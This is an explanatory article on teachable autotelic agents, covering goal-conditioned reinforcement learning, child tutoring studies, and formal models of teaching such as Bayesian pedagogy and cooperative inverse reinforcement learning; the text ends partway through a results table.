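# Teachable autotelic agents: teaching artificial learners that set their own goals

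## How an agent can set its own goals and judge its own success

An autotelic agent is a learning program, sometimes in control of a robot, that invents its own goals, practises them, and rewards itself when it judges that it has reached them. The word comes from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end, or goal). With most learning programs, an engineer decides what the program should achieve and writes the rule that scores it. Researchers who build autotelic agents want a machine that learns a range of skills without anyone listing them beforehand, roughly as a child does at play.

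Work on teachable autotelic agents adds a teacher, either a person or another program, who deliberately chooses what to describe, what to demonstrate and which goals to suggest, while the agent continues to choose goals of its own. Researchers study how a teacher changes what the agent counts as success, and whether teaching makes a self-directed learner easier to steer. Answering either question clearly requires some knowledge of how the agent works internally.

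The idea came into the field from psychology. Steels (2003) applied an "autotelic principle" to simulated agents that were developing a language. Each agent monitored the difficulty of its tasks and its own skill, and kept the two in balance. Developmental robotics, which models children's learning in machines, then built robots that explore by setting themselves goals, and researchers later moved the approach to deep neural networks. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys this convergence. The newest agents run on language models. In the experiment behind *Is this machine playing?* (2026), nobody prompts the agent to invent tasks or to play, and the researchers watch whether it does so anyway.

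### From one reward to many goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, and the surroundings change in a way that depends on the old state and the action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of future rewards, which are usually discounted. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a constant no greater than 1. In the standard setting, the reward function is part of the problem and the agent has no access to it, so the agent receives a reward for each action it takes but cannot work out what reward another action would have earned.

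A goal-conditioned policy takes both the state and the current goal as input. One network can then push a block left under one goal and right under another, and use what it learns about gripping for both. But a policy only produces actions, so the agent also needs a way to determine whether it has reached the goal. Colas and colleagues therefore define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact representation of the goal, such as a set of coordinates, an image or a sentence, and R is a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it.

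Success tests come in several forms. If the goal is a target position for a block, the test can return 1 when the block is within a set distance of the target and 0 otherwise. If the goal is a sentence, the test can be a classifier that takes a scene and the sentence and returns yes or no. The test determines what the goal means in practice, so two agents with the same sentence as their goal may learn to do different things if their tests accept different scenes.

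Most agents that "reward themselves" are less independent than the phrase may suggest. Colas and colleagues count an agent as autotelic if it selects its own goals, even when an engineer supplied both the set of goals and the tests for success. Of the 27 systems they classify, only six learn their success tests. In the other 21, the agent chooses which goal to attempt, but a person has defined what counts as achieving it.

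### One goal on a table of blocks

Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, built an agent called DECSTR, which controls a simulated robot arm in front of three coloured blocks, say red, blue and green. The agent describes any scene with nine yes-or-no values. Three record whether each pair of blocks is close together. The other six record whether one block is above another, with two values per pair because "red above blue" and "blue above red" are different facts. Of the 512 possible patterns, the arm can physically produce 35, including stacks and pyramids. A goal is one of these patterns. The success test compares the pattern on the table with the goal and gives a reward if they match.

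One possible goal is to have the blue block next to the red block, with the green block apart from both and nothing stacked. The agent represents this goal as one yes and eight noes. It observes the table, picks this goal, and runs its policy with the goal as input. Suppose the arm pushes the blue block too hard, so that it slides past the red one and stops beside the green one. Two values then don't match the goal, so the success test gives no reward. The agent stores the sequence of moves in memory and periodically updates its policy using batches of stored moves. Then it picks another goal and starts again. More advanced agents also use the update step to revise their goal representations and the success test.

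Early in training, nearly every attempt fails, like the failed push. Hindsight relabelling lets the agent learn from these attempts. The agent replays the stored moves as though its goal had been the outcome it actually reached, here "blue next to green", and runs the success test again with that goal. The test now gives a reward, and the policy learns one way of bringing blue next to green. This is legitimate because the goal affects what the arm does but not how the blocks slide.

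Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, measured how much relabelling helps. In one test, an agent had to reproduce a random target pattern on a row of switches by flipping one switch per action, with no signal of whether it was getting closer. An ordinary learner solved the task with up to 13 switches. With relabelling, the same learner solved it with 50, where there are around a quadrillion possible patterns. They also tested a simulated robot arm on pushing a box, sliding a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The best substitute goals were outcomes from later in the same attempt, and the worst were outcomes drawn at random from the whole of training.

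Relabelling only works if the agent can apply its success test to any goal and any outcome, so it suits an agent that has its own test. It also trains the agent on the test's mistakes. If the test wrongly classifies a scene as "blue next to green", the agent learns the same error from every relabelled copy of that scene.

### Choosing what to practise

An agent that picked goals at random would spend much of its time on goals it can already achieve or never will. To avoid this, several systems use goals of intermediate difficulty. But Colas and colleagues point out that a goal the agent achieves half the time by pure luck will always look intermediate, even though practice teaches the agent nothing about it.

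Learning progress avoids the trap by tracking the change in the success rate instead of its level. Strictly, what matters is how much the agent would improve if it practised a goal from now on. Since nobody can measure that in advance, most methods substitute recent improvement. DECSTR sorts the patterns it has discovered into five groups by order of discovery, on the theory that easy patterns turn up early. It tests itself regularly and keeps its last 1,800 results for each group. Competence, C, is the success rate over the newer half of those results, and learning progress, LP, is that rate minus the rate over the older half. The chance of picking a group is proportional to

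(1 − C) × |LP|.

Suppose the agent has 95% success on one group and a recent gain of one point. That group scores 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. A group with 40% success and a gain of twenty points scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the agent picks it about 240 times as often. A group in which the agent has never succeeded scores zero. Because the score uses the absolute value of LP, the agent also practises a group where its performance has dropped by twenty points, and so returns to what it is forgetting.

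Estimating progress gets hard when there are many goals. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent 25,000 goals in a small text world, 80% of them impossible. Repeatedly testing the agent on every goal would have been impractical, so they trained the model to predict its own chance of success from a goal's wording, which let experience with one goal inform the estimates for similar ones. They measured learning progress as the gap between the model's current predictions and those of an older copy. Among methods that didn't use an expert's grouping of the goals, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category of possible goal. A method that used this grouping learned even faster, mainly because the expert had grouped all the impossible goals together.

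### Four places where a partner can act

So far the agent has had no social partner, meaning any person or program that describes, demonstrates or proposes things to it. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021), a roadmap for the field, identifies two things such a partner can influence, the agent's goal representations and its choice of goals. The block example suggests a finer division into four places where a partner can influence the agent, and the later sections sort their evidence by these four.

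1. **The success test.** Imagine an agent with no built-in notion of "next to". Its partner comments on scenes ("the blue block is next to the red block") and the agent trains a classifier on the pairs of scene and sentence. If the partner only ever says this when the blocks touch, the agent will probably learn to reward itself only for touching blocks. A partner with looser habits would produce an agent that is satisfied with a gap. DECSTR is closed to this kind of influence, since its designers fixed what "close" means.

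2. **The repertoire of goals and the time spent on each.** DECSTR can only choose patterns that it has already come across, so a partner can widen its choice by arranging the table. Akakzia and colleagues programmed one to do so. After an initial period of solitary exploration, it began 21% of episodes with a stack of two blocks and 9% with a stack of three, and in half of all episodes it put a block in the gripper. A partner could also simply propose "blue next to red" again and again. The agent would then practise that goal more, and the scenes that satisfy it would stay the same.

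3. **The inference from a signal to a goal.** "Put the blue block next to the red one" leaves the green block's place open, and a demonstration is no clearer if green happens to be standing nearby. Akakzia and colleagues worked out that a starting scene and one of their 102 sentences are compatible, on average, with 16.7 final patterns. DECSTR learns to generate such patterns, tries one, and can switch to another if it fails. That flexibility helps when any of them will do. When the partner has a particular one in mind, an agent with a sound test and a skilled policy can still build the wrong thing.

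4. **Extra rewards during training.** A partner might hand out a bonus whenever the blue block moves towards the red one. The agent's own test stays as it was, but the policy now also learns from the bonus. The risk is that the two diverge. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried replacing their yes-or-no reward with one based on distance, and the arm then learned none of the three jobs, with or without relabelling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box at all, apparently because clumsy early pushes cost it reward. Those were simple formulas and no partner was involved, so the result is a warning about bonuses in general and says little about a thoughtful teacher's.

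A partner's lessons can change the agent's test for success, how much it practices, its guesses about what the partner means, or the bonuses it receives. If an agent puts blue next to red more often after a week of lessons, any of these four changes could be responsible, but their effects should differ once the partner leaves. A changed test continues to shape what the agent learns. Extra practice leaves a skill behind, though the agent may stop choosing to use it. A better guess about what the partner meant helps only while there is a partner to interpret, and a policy that depended on bonuses may drift when they stop. An experiment can tell these changes apart only if it varies one while holding some of the others fixed.

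### What steering means

Steering an agent means changing, with little effort, which goals it pursues, what it accepts as success, or whether it gives up a goal. The effort might be measured in sentences, demonstrations or hours of retraining.

Most experiments with teachers measure how fast an agent learns or how many goals it masters, not how easily a partner can steer it. Learning faster means reaching the same success rate in fewer attempts. For DECSTR, mastering more goals means being able to produce more of the 35 patterns. Either can improve without the agent becoming easier to steer. An agent that masters all 35 patterns in half the usual time may still keep stacking after its partner has asked it to leave the blue block alone. An agent that knows only three patterns but drops any of them when asked would be easier to steer. More skill can help indirectly, since a partner cannot redirect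 an agent to a goal it has no means of reaching, but that has to be shown case by case.

Steering an agent also involves more than getting it to obey a request immediately. Sigaud and colleagues describe an agent that immediately pursues any goal its tutor suggests, but they regard this as unrealistic. They would rather have an agent that weighs the tutor's goals against its own, which would make some agents more teachable than others. Nachkov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, seek a balance by having their language-model agent read the user's message before generating its goal, so the user can comment even on how it should generate goals. How many comments it takes to change the agent's course, and how long the change lasts, have to be measured separately.

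Of everything in the definition, the basic loop handles giving up a goal worst. The agent picks a goal at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. However well the agent has learned to stack, a partner can't stop the arm halfway unless the designers have built in a way to do it.

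## The proposal and the studies of children behind it

Sigaud and colleagues open their roadmap, first released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, with the problem that autonomy and usefulness seem to contradict each other. Nobody would call an agent intelligent if people had to tell it what to do at every step. But an agent that decided everything for itself, with no regard for human needs or ethics, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. An agent that keeps its goal to the end of the episode, whatever its partner wants, is a small case of this problem.

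As a remedy, they propose a weaker kind of autonomy, which they equate with being autotelic and which allows outside influence. A teacher who can change how the agent represents its goals, or which ones it picks, might make it useful without dictating its actions. They take children as their model. Parents constantly influence what a child does but cannot fully control it, and Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine's education could follow "the normal teaching of a child".

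Many designs lie between the two extremes, though. A chess program works out every move without step-by-step instruction, but its designers choose its goal. The case for self-chosen goals therefore needs a further premise, which Sigaud and colleagues supply when they discuss the limits of instruction. A learner that keeps acquiring skills indefinitely needs an endless supply of tasks, and no teacher has the time to monitor its progress and keep providing them. Agents that work among people will also need skills peculiar to a region or social group, which they can learn only by dealing with those people. These are good reasons to want an agent that finds some goals for itself and learns others from people, but they don't settle how much influence the teacher would keep, since an agent that took up one suggestion in a hundred would still fit the definition.

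### Guided play and the gap in the middle

Education researchers distinguish three ways children learn, and Sigaud and colleagues match two of them to branches of AI. In direct instruction, an adult sets the child's goals step by step, much as a person trains an agent with instructions, feedback or demonstrations in interactive reinforcement learning. In free play, children discover things on their own, as isolated autotelic agents do. In guided play, the child still explores, but an adult helps the child learn more from it, for example by leaving a wide block within reach of a child whose towers keep toppling. Sigaud and colleagues find no counterpart to guided play in the AI research of the time, apart from three early attempts that they helped build.

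Sigaud and colleagues present guided play as the most efficient of the three, citing one article by Yu, Shafto and colleagues, but do not say how large the advantage is or which skills it applies to. They also rely on an experiment by Sobel and Sommerville, in which some children played freely with a toy before an adult got involved, while others watched the adult first. They take the result to mean that free play lets children form their own motivations, which a tutor can later regulate. The experiment's title is about causal learning, so the connection to motivation looks like their own interpretation.

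Guided play includes different kinds of help, and an agent would need different mechanisms to benefit from each. An adult who moves a block changes which goals the child comes across, while one who says "that one's wobbly" may be changing what the child counts as a good tower. An engineer therefore couldn't tell what to build just from knowing that guided play helps, even if the advantage were large.

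### Thirty children and a pyramid

Sigaud and colleagues draw most on *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976). In that study, thirty children aged three, four and five each worked with the same tutor on a puzzle of 21 wooden blocks, which fit together with pegs and holes to form the levels of a pyramid. Each child first played freely with the blocks for a short time. The tutor then let the child do as much as possible alone, tried verbal help before stepping in, and chose what to do next based on whether the child had succeeded or failed. This kind of temporary help became known as scaffolding.

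Three of the tutor's tasks concerned motivation. Recruitment meant getting the child to work on the pyramid instead of whatever the child had in mind. Direction maintenance meant keeping the child at it, and frustration control meant preventing the child from giving up. The other tasks were to simplify the child's task, draw attention to the features that mattered, and demonstrate. Wood (2021) recalls in *The Why?* that mothers in related early studies simplified the task by resting a hand over a block to hide it, so that the child would not get absorbed in it.

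This study is an odd foundation for a proposal about self-chosen goals, because the adult chose the pyramid and the children chose only how to build it. It does show that a tutor can get a self-directed learner to adopt someone else's goal, and that this takes continuing work. But all three motivational tasks encourage the child to persist, so a tutor who wanted a child to leave a pyramid half built would need some other technique.

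The observations about imitation carry over better. According to Sigaud and colleagues, the original study reports "not a single instance of what might be called blind matching behaviour". Children copied only acts they could already perform fairly well, and used a demonstration to find out what to do next. The tutor often demonstrated a tidier version of something the child had just tried, which required a theory of the child's performance as well as of the puzzle.

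Machines usually learn from demonstrations in cruder ways. One method puts the expert's recorded moves into the learner's memory as if they were its own experience, and another trains a policy to reproduce them. Both assume that teacher and learner can take the same actions and see the scene the same way, which is rarely true of a person and a robot arm. Sigaud and colleagues therefore want agents that infer the goal of a demonstration and then reach it by their own means. The pyramid study supports the claim that young children do this. It had no comparison group of children who copied blindly, so it cannot show how much the children gained by not copying blindly.

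### Whether it helps to adapt to the learner

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky defined the "zone of proximal development" as the range between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. The zone moves as the child learns, so Sigaud and colleagues conclude that a tutor has to keep adjusting.

An agent that tracks its own learning progress can miss goals in this zone, because it records only what it has managed alone. DECSTR's formula gives a score of zero to any group of goals in which the agent has never succeeded, even though it might reach some of them with a little help. A teacher who can tell which ones can give the agent information that it cannot compute for itself.

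People often treat scaffolding as the practical form of Vygotsky's zone. The two ideas have separate origins, as Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, points out: the scaffolding researchers did not originally cite Vygotsky, and educators joined the ideas after his writings reached a Western audience in 1978. In the same year David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton turned the tutor's adjustments into a rule and tested it. Wood describes five levels of help:

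1. general encouragement, such as "you have a go";
2. a specific hint in words, such as a suggestion to find the next biggest blocks;
3. a hint together with pointing;
4. preparing the next action, so that the child has only to choose between two options;
5. demonstrating the action.

The tutor moves towards demonstration after a failure and towards encouragement after a success. The 1978 experiment compared this "contingent" teaching with three less responsive methods in 32 children, eight per group. Hendrick puts the contingent group's advantage at 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for any teaching method.

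In the preregistered study *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds. They randomly assigned each child to contingent instruction, demonstration, verbal instruction or a mix of demonstration and verbal instruction, then watched the children do the puzzle alone. Contingent instruction gave no advantage in how much the children built or how efficiently or independently they worked. Hendrick reports that the other three groups performed much like the corresponding groups in 1978. Only the eight children who received contingent instruction in 1978 stood out. They had attempted the task far more often, which could easily be chance in such a small group.

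This is the best available evidence on the rule, and it is negative. It does not count against teaching in general, since every group received some. Smit cautions in Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* that it does not show scaffolding is useless either. The tutors followed the protocol about 69% of the time, close to the 70% in the original study, and Smit suspects that many three-year-olds could not keep their attention on a task shared with an adult. A program would have neither difficulty. Still, a designer who gives a simulated teacher the rule "more help after failure, less after success" can no longer cite the studies of children as proof that it works.

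By 2002, Wood had already grown cautious about contingent tutoring, describing it in a talk as an ideal that was almost impossible to achieve and not often seen in everyday life. Wood added that a species that could learn only under such conditions would be dangerously brittle, and admitted having no general answer to how long a tutor should let a learner struggle. More than 600 children had tried the puzzle by then, and new ones still came up with solutions that its designer had never imagined. Wood's advice was to lead by following. If a child ignores a hint and does something else that is useful, the tutor should normally switch to the child's aim, unless one step has to come before the other. This approach is much closer to guided play than the five-level rule is, but it is harder for the teacher, who must recognise a goal that the learner has never stated.

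### Signals of teaching, and speech that turns inward

Children also seem to notice when someone is teaching them. Sigaud and colleagues adopt Csibra and Gergely's 2009 account of this, called natural pedagogy, in which caregivers mark a lesson with eye contact, pointing or exaggerated movements, and children pick up on these cues. For example, one adult might catch a child's eye, lift a blue block high and set it down slowly beside a red one, while another might happen to leave the same blocks side by side when clearing the table. The final pattern is the same, but only the first adult has given evidence of a goal that the child should learn. An agent that records only the final pattern will miss this difference. The infant studies that Sigaud and colleagues cite, such as one in which newborns preferred faces that looked straight at them, show sensitivity to such cues, but not how much the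 cues speed up learning.

Vygotsky also contributed the idea of internalisation to the roadmap. He held that higher mental abilities appear first between people and only later within one person. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a child who first counts aloud with an adult's guidance, then silently and without it. Similarly, parents describe what a child is doing, direct the child's attention and break tasks into parts. Children later talk themselves through tasks aloud, especially when the task is hard, and eventually do so silently. On this view, children form a working model of the tutor, which they use to guide and judge themselves when the tutor has gone.

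For an artificial agent, the judging is the important part, because absorbing a teacher's judgement would change how the agent decides whether it has succeeded. If it absorbed only the teacher's suggestions, it would just have more things to practise.

### Nineteen properties

Sigaud and colleagues turn all of this into a checklist of nineteen properties and score existing systems on it. Three of those systems, IMAGINE, DECSTR and GANGSTR, are autotelic agents that are somewhat open to teaching. IMAGINE learns from a partner's descriptions, and GANGSTR takes goal suggestions from a simulated tutor.

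| Group | Properties on the checklist | Missing from all three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Learner: self-direction | Sets its own goals; keeps finding new ones; learns from few attempts; builds complex skills from simple ones | None |
| Learner: social awareness | Responds to social signals; masters language; recognises teaching; learns by watching others | Recognising teaching; learning by watching |
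| Learner: social inference | Models the tutor; internalises; allows for how and why the tutor chose a signal | Allowing for how and why |
| Tutor | Regulates motivation; keeps the learner in its zone; demonstrates in order to teach; models the learner | Teaching by demonstration |
| Process | Tutor communicates; tutor acts on the task; learner communicates; learner reveals itself by acting | Tutor acting on the task; learner communicating |

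IMAGINE has five of the nineteen properties in full, DECSTR four and GANGSTR eleven. Programs that reason about a partner's beliefs and intentions have all six in the right-hand column, but they don't keep inventing and mastering new goals. Sigaud and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of program would leave only mastery of language missing, and language models have since largely supplied that. A tally across separate programs cannot show whether the parts would work together.

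The table's scores need some care. The table marks GANGSTR as not responding to a "task-based tutoring strategy", while the text says that it does. The table fits the definitions better, because task-based tutoring means performing or showing the task, and GANGSTR's tutor only names a goal, which is a form of instruction. The marks for internalisation are stranger, and they don't show what a teacher has changed in an agent. GANGSTR gets full credit because it memorises pairs of suggested goals and rehearses them alone. IMAGINE gets none, although it learns from its partner's descriptions how to recognise success, which is closer to what Vygotsky had in mind.

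The absence of any communication from the learner may matter more than one row out of nineteen suggests. Wood reports that children who know less and struggle more are, on average, less likely to ask for help and less able to use it. If self-directed machines behave the same way, a teacher who waits for them to ask will tend to miss those struggling most.

### Whether culture brings values with it

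In a related paper, *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) propose immersing autotelic agents in human language and culture. They expect benefits beyond faster learning, including "better alignment with human values, norms and customs". An agent in isolation could never find out what people care about, but one that takes in their language will pick up their categories and customs, and can later give itself the kind of guidance it used to get from them.

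The evidence makes a fair case that language helps a learner to generalise, explore and plan, but none of the studies measured whether an agent's values moved closer to anybody's. Agents that have learned to grasp blue objects and to put green objects on a table can grasp green ones without further training. Agents that look for novelty in descriptions of the world explore better than agents that look for it in raw images, where leaves moving in the wind always count as new. In people, interfering with inner speech seems to impair spatial orientation. The closest example to a change in values is IMAGINE, which invents goals by recombining its partner's sentences. Its partner talks about objects and what one can do with them, so the invented goals are about objects as well. This is a real cultural influence, but it affects what the agent pays attention to rather than its values.

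An agent can learn about a value without adopting it. It may learn that people hate having their towers knocked over and use this just to predict when they will get angry. The knowledge restrains the agent only if it enters the success test or the choice of goals, and exposure to language doesn't guarantee that. Colas and colleagues suggest language models as a stand-in for culture, but acknowledge that these models carry falsehoods and harmful biases. They also note that culture can hold back good ideas, as belief in an Earth-centred universe delayed acceptance of the Sun-centred one. They would like agents to test what they inherit and revise it from experience, but an agent with that freedom could presumably revise inherited norms as well as factual beliefs. They end by asking how to train cultural models so that agents turn out ethical and useful, which leaves the alignment claim a hypothesis.

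### From children to machines

Children pursue their own goals and can also be taught, so the combination that Sigaud and colleagues propose is at least coherent. The evidence from tutoring studies about how teachers behave may transfer best to machines, because the same sort of people will often be teaching them. They will point, tidy up a learner's clumsy attempt and expect the learner to understand. Sigaud and colleagues note that untrained users already teach reinforcement learners in ways that the standard methods do not allow for. However, people may treat a robot arm differently from a three-year-old.

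The evidence about which properties a machine needs is much weaker. A child has nearly all the learner's properties on the checklist at once, and an observer cannot remove one to see its effect. Children also start with many habits that an artificial agent lacks unless someone builds them in or trains them. Wood describes how, by eight to ten months, babies look back and forth between objects and people, and look at whoever is near when they reach for something too far away. A lesson that works for a child may do little for an agent without such habits.

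A program can also practice far more than a child can. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning took the equivalent of centuries of human experience. A tutor helps a child by saving them ten attempts at building a pyramid, but ten fewer attempts hardly matter for a simulated arm that makes millions. Guided play could be the most efficient way for children to learn and still make little difference to such an agent. Saving attempts would matter more for a physical robot, which wears out and works at the pace of the people around it.

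Answering these questions requires experiments on the machines themselves. For this purpose, Kovač and colleagues built the SocialAI School, a set of simple grid worlds in which an agent meets scripted partners in situations modelled on experiments with children. Among other things, they tested whether an agent that has learned to follow a pointing gesture can do so in a new setting, and what happens when its surroundings offer graded help. An experimenter can also take the help away and train the same agent again from the beginning, which nobody can do with a child. The researchers present ideas from child psychology as a guide for AI research and do not claim that the tool is enough to produce a socially competent agent.

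## Formal models of teaching and of learning from a teacher

A learner can conclude more from a scene that a teacher arranged than from the same scene produced by chance. To build a machine that takes this difference into account, a designer has to decide how much more it should conclude. The designer can calculate this with probability theory, but only if the learner knows how its teacher chooses what to show.

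A learner using Bayes' rule starts with a degree of belief in each hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of seeing the signal if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of the signal depends on why the learner sees that signal rather than another. Most models of learning assume that examples arrive more or less at random, but a teacher picks them on purpose.

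### A teacher who anticipates the learner

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe teaching with two equations. Let h be a hypothesis, such as the goal a teacher has in mind, and d the data that the teacher shows. The teacher's rule is

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ [P_learner(h | d)]^α

In words, a teacher who wants to convey h picks each possible d in proportion to how strongly it would make the learner believe h, raised to the power α. The learner's rule is Bayes' rule, applied to data from such a teacher:

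P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) P(h) / Σ_h′ P_teacher(d | h′) P(h′)

Here P(h) is the learner's prior belief in hypothesis h, and the sum runs over all hypotheses. The constant α measures how selective the teacher is. When α is zero, the teacher is equally likely to pick any valid example, and as α grows, the teacher's choices narrow to the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. They favour a teacher who tends to pick good examples over one who insists on the best, because the latter is more likely to fail when the learner reasons differently than expected.

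Each rule depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks valid examples at random, work out what a learner should conclude from this teacher, then what a teacher should pick for this learner, and repeat both steps until the numbers stop changing. There can be several solutions, and the starting assumption determines which one the process reaches. Shafto and colleagues claim only that the result predicts what people do, not that people go through these rounds in their heads.

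In one of their tests, the rectangle game, a teacher knows where a rectangle lies on a board and labels a few points as inside or outside it. A learner would need six well-placed points to be certain of the rectangle, and these could take a very long time to turn up by chance. The equations predict that a teacher with two inside points will put them in opposite corners, and that the learner, expecting this, will draw the tightest rectangle around them. When students played the teacher, after an adjustment for area, 87% of their inside points fell in the corners and 97% of their outside points fell close to the edge. Students who believed that a teacher had picked two inside points drew rectangles as predicted, while students who had picked the points themselves did not.

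A rectangle on a board determines which points are inside it, much as an agent's success test determines which scenes meet a goal. The same mathematics therefore applies to teaching an agent what "next to" means. A good teacher would show one pair of blocks just close enough to qualify and another pair slightly too far apart.

In another experiment, 84 people looked at three cards with lines of different lengths and judged which other lengths belonged to the same category. Shafto and colleagues varied whether the cards had been chosen by a teacher or at random, and separately varied which of these they told the participants. People who thought a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of lengths. As the model predicted, the range was narrowest among people who had random cards but believed a teacher had chosen them. They apparently assumed that their cards covered the extremes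 of the category, which three random cards seldom do.

People also reasoned more like the model after teaching. In an experiment on causal relationships among three variables, participants who had taught first showed all four effects the model predicts for learners, while those who went straight to learning from a teacher showed two. People may therefore need some practice before they interpret a teacher's choices as the model predicts, and we can't assume that an untrained user and a machine will do so from the start.

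### A worked example with two goals

Suppose a teacher shows an agent a finished scene in which the blue block is next to the red one. Goal A requires the green block to stand apart from both, while goal B allows it to stand anywhere. The teacher can show a scene with green apart (signal 1) or a scene with green touching the others (signal 2). A teacher with goal A can show only signal 1, whereas a naive teacher with goal B shows the two signals equally often. Before the demonstration, the two goals are equally likely.

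The agent sees signal 1. A literal learner reasons that the teacher would certainly send it under A and would send it half the time under B, so

P(A | 1) = 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

Now let the teacher anticipate this learner. If the goal is B, signal 1 would leave the learner with a belief of only 1/3 in B, while signal 2 would make it certain. A teacher who picks in proportion to these beliefs uses signal 1 for B with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. A learner who knows this concludes that

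P(A | 1) = 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.80.

After one more round, the teacher uses signal 1 for B only 1/6 of the time, and the learner assigns A a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86. Further rounds raise this to 8/9, 10/11 and so on. In the limit, signal 1 means A and signal 2 means B.

But if the teacher was naive all along, 2/3 was the right confidence in A and 0.86 is too high. When a naive teacher sends signal 1, the goal is B one time in three, whereas the learner expects one time in seven. The learner's best guess is A in either case, so the mistake only does harm when the agent uses its confidence to decide something else, such as whether to ask for another signal. An agent that requests a second signal whenever it is less than 80% sure would ask at 2/3 and go ahead at 0.86. A learner that had carried the reasoning to its limit would be certain of A after signal 1. If the naive teacher then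 sent signal 2, the learner would have ruled out both goals.

### The same reasoning in language

Linguists use nearly the same equations to explain how listeners get more from a sentence than its literal meaning. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) illustrates them with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker must refer to one of these with a single word. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each. But a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", so a pragmatic listener gives the blue square 0.6.

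In this model, a speaker who means object s picks word u in proportion to exp(α[log P(s | u) − C(u)]), where P(s | u) is the literal listener's belief and C(u) is the effort of saying u. If every word takes the same effort, this rule matches the teacher's rule in the model of Shafto and colleagues. The main difference is that the speech model usually stops after one or two rounds, while theirs continues until the probabilities stop changing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* that both are versions of one procedure, in which teacher and learner take turns rescaling a table of signals and hypotheses. The number of rounds can affect what the listener concludes. For example, "Two of the apples are red" is literally true when three are red, and the listener becomes certain that the speaker means exactly two only if the rounds continue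 until the probabilities stop changing.

### A reward that only one player knows

In the models so far, the learner only has to form a belief. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes teaching part of a task. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming the person acts as well as possible for their own purposes. The paper identifies two flaws in using this to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that adopted the person's reward function would want coffee for itself instead of fetching it for the person. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because the robot never learns where the spare supplies are or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

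Their alternative is a game for two players, a person and a robot. At the start, a value θ is drawn at random, which determines what is worth doing. Only the person sees θ, but both players know how likely each value was. At every step, both observe the state s, act, and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the robot. The rules don't explicitly include teaching or learning, but both are useful because the robot can obtain more reward for the pair once it knows θ.

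A small example shows how much a person might give up to teach a robot. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. At θ = 0.49, someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

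The same calculation works for other values of θ. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) in total, and the mixed option is always worth 51. Making one of each is therefore best whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An expert who ignored the effect on the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. Optimal play includes active teaching because the person's actions affect both the task and what the robot believes, and the second effect can be worth far more.

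Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same thing in a larger simulation, in which a simulated person moved around a grid and a robot inferred which places were valuable. Across 500 reward functions, the person in expert demonstrations tended to go straight to the best place and stay there. When the person gave instructive demonstrations, which also included visits to other good places, the robot did better on all three measures. The robot learned most from a teacher when it expected a person to behave well but not perfectly. If it expected perfection, too many reward functions fit the same path for it to tell them apart.

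However, strictly optimal play requires the two players to agree on a joint policy before the person sees θ. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow such a policy.

### Cooking with a robot that expects to be taught

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace the prior agreement with an assumption from psychology. The person is "noisily rational" and chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the total reward that the team can expect after that action, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Since Q takes into account how the robot's belief will change, the person tends to favour informative actions. The robot knows this and updates accordingly:

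new belief in θ ∝ P(action | θ) × old belief in θ.

In Shafto and colleagues' model, the teacher wants the learner to hold the right belief. This person wants dinner and teaches the learner only as far as doing so helps them get it.

Fisac and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen. In one game, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad and the person cannot tell it otherwise. When the person waits instead of adding spinach, the literal robot learns nothing useful from the pause, while the pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and helps make soup. The person makes the same moves in both versions, so the results differ only because the robots interpret those moves differently.

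They also ran games with four recipes, in which the robot started with no information about which one the person wanted. The table gives the share of games that ended with the right dish.

| Simulated person | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Pragmatic-pedagogic method |
|---|---|---|
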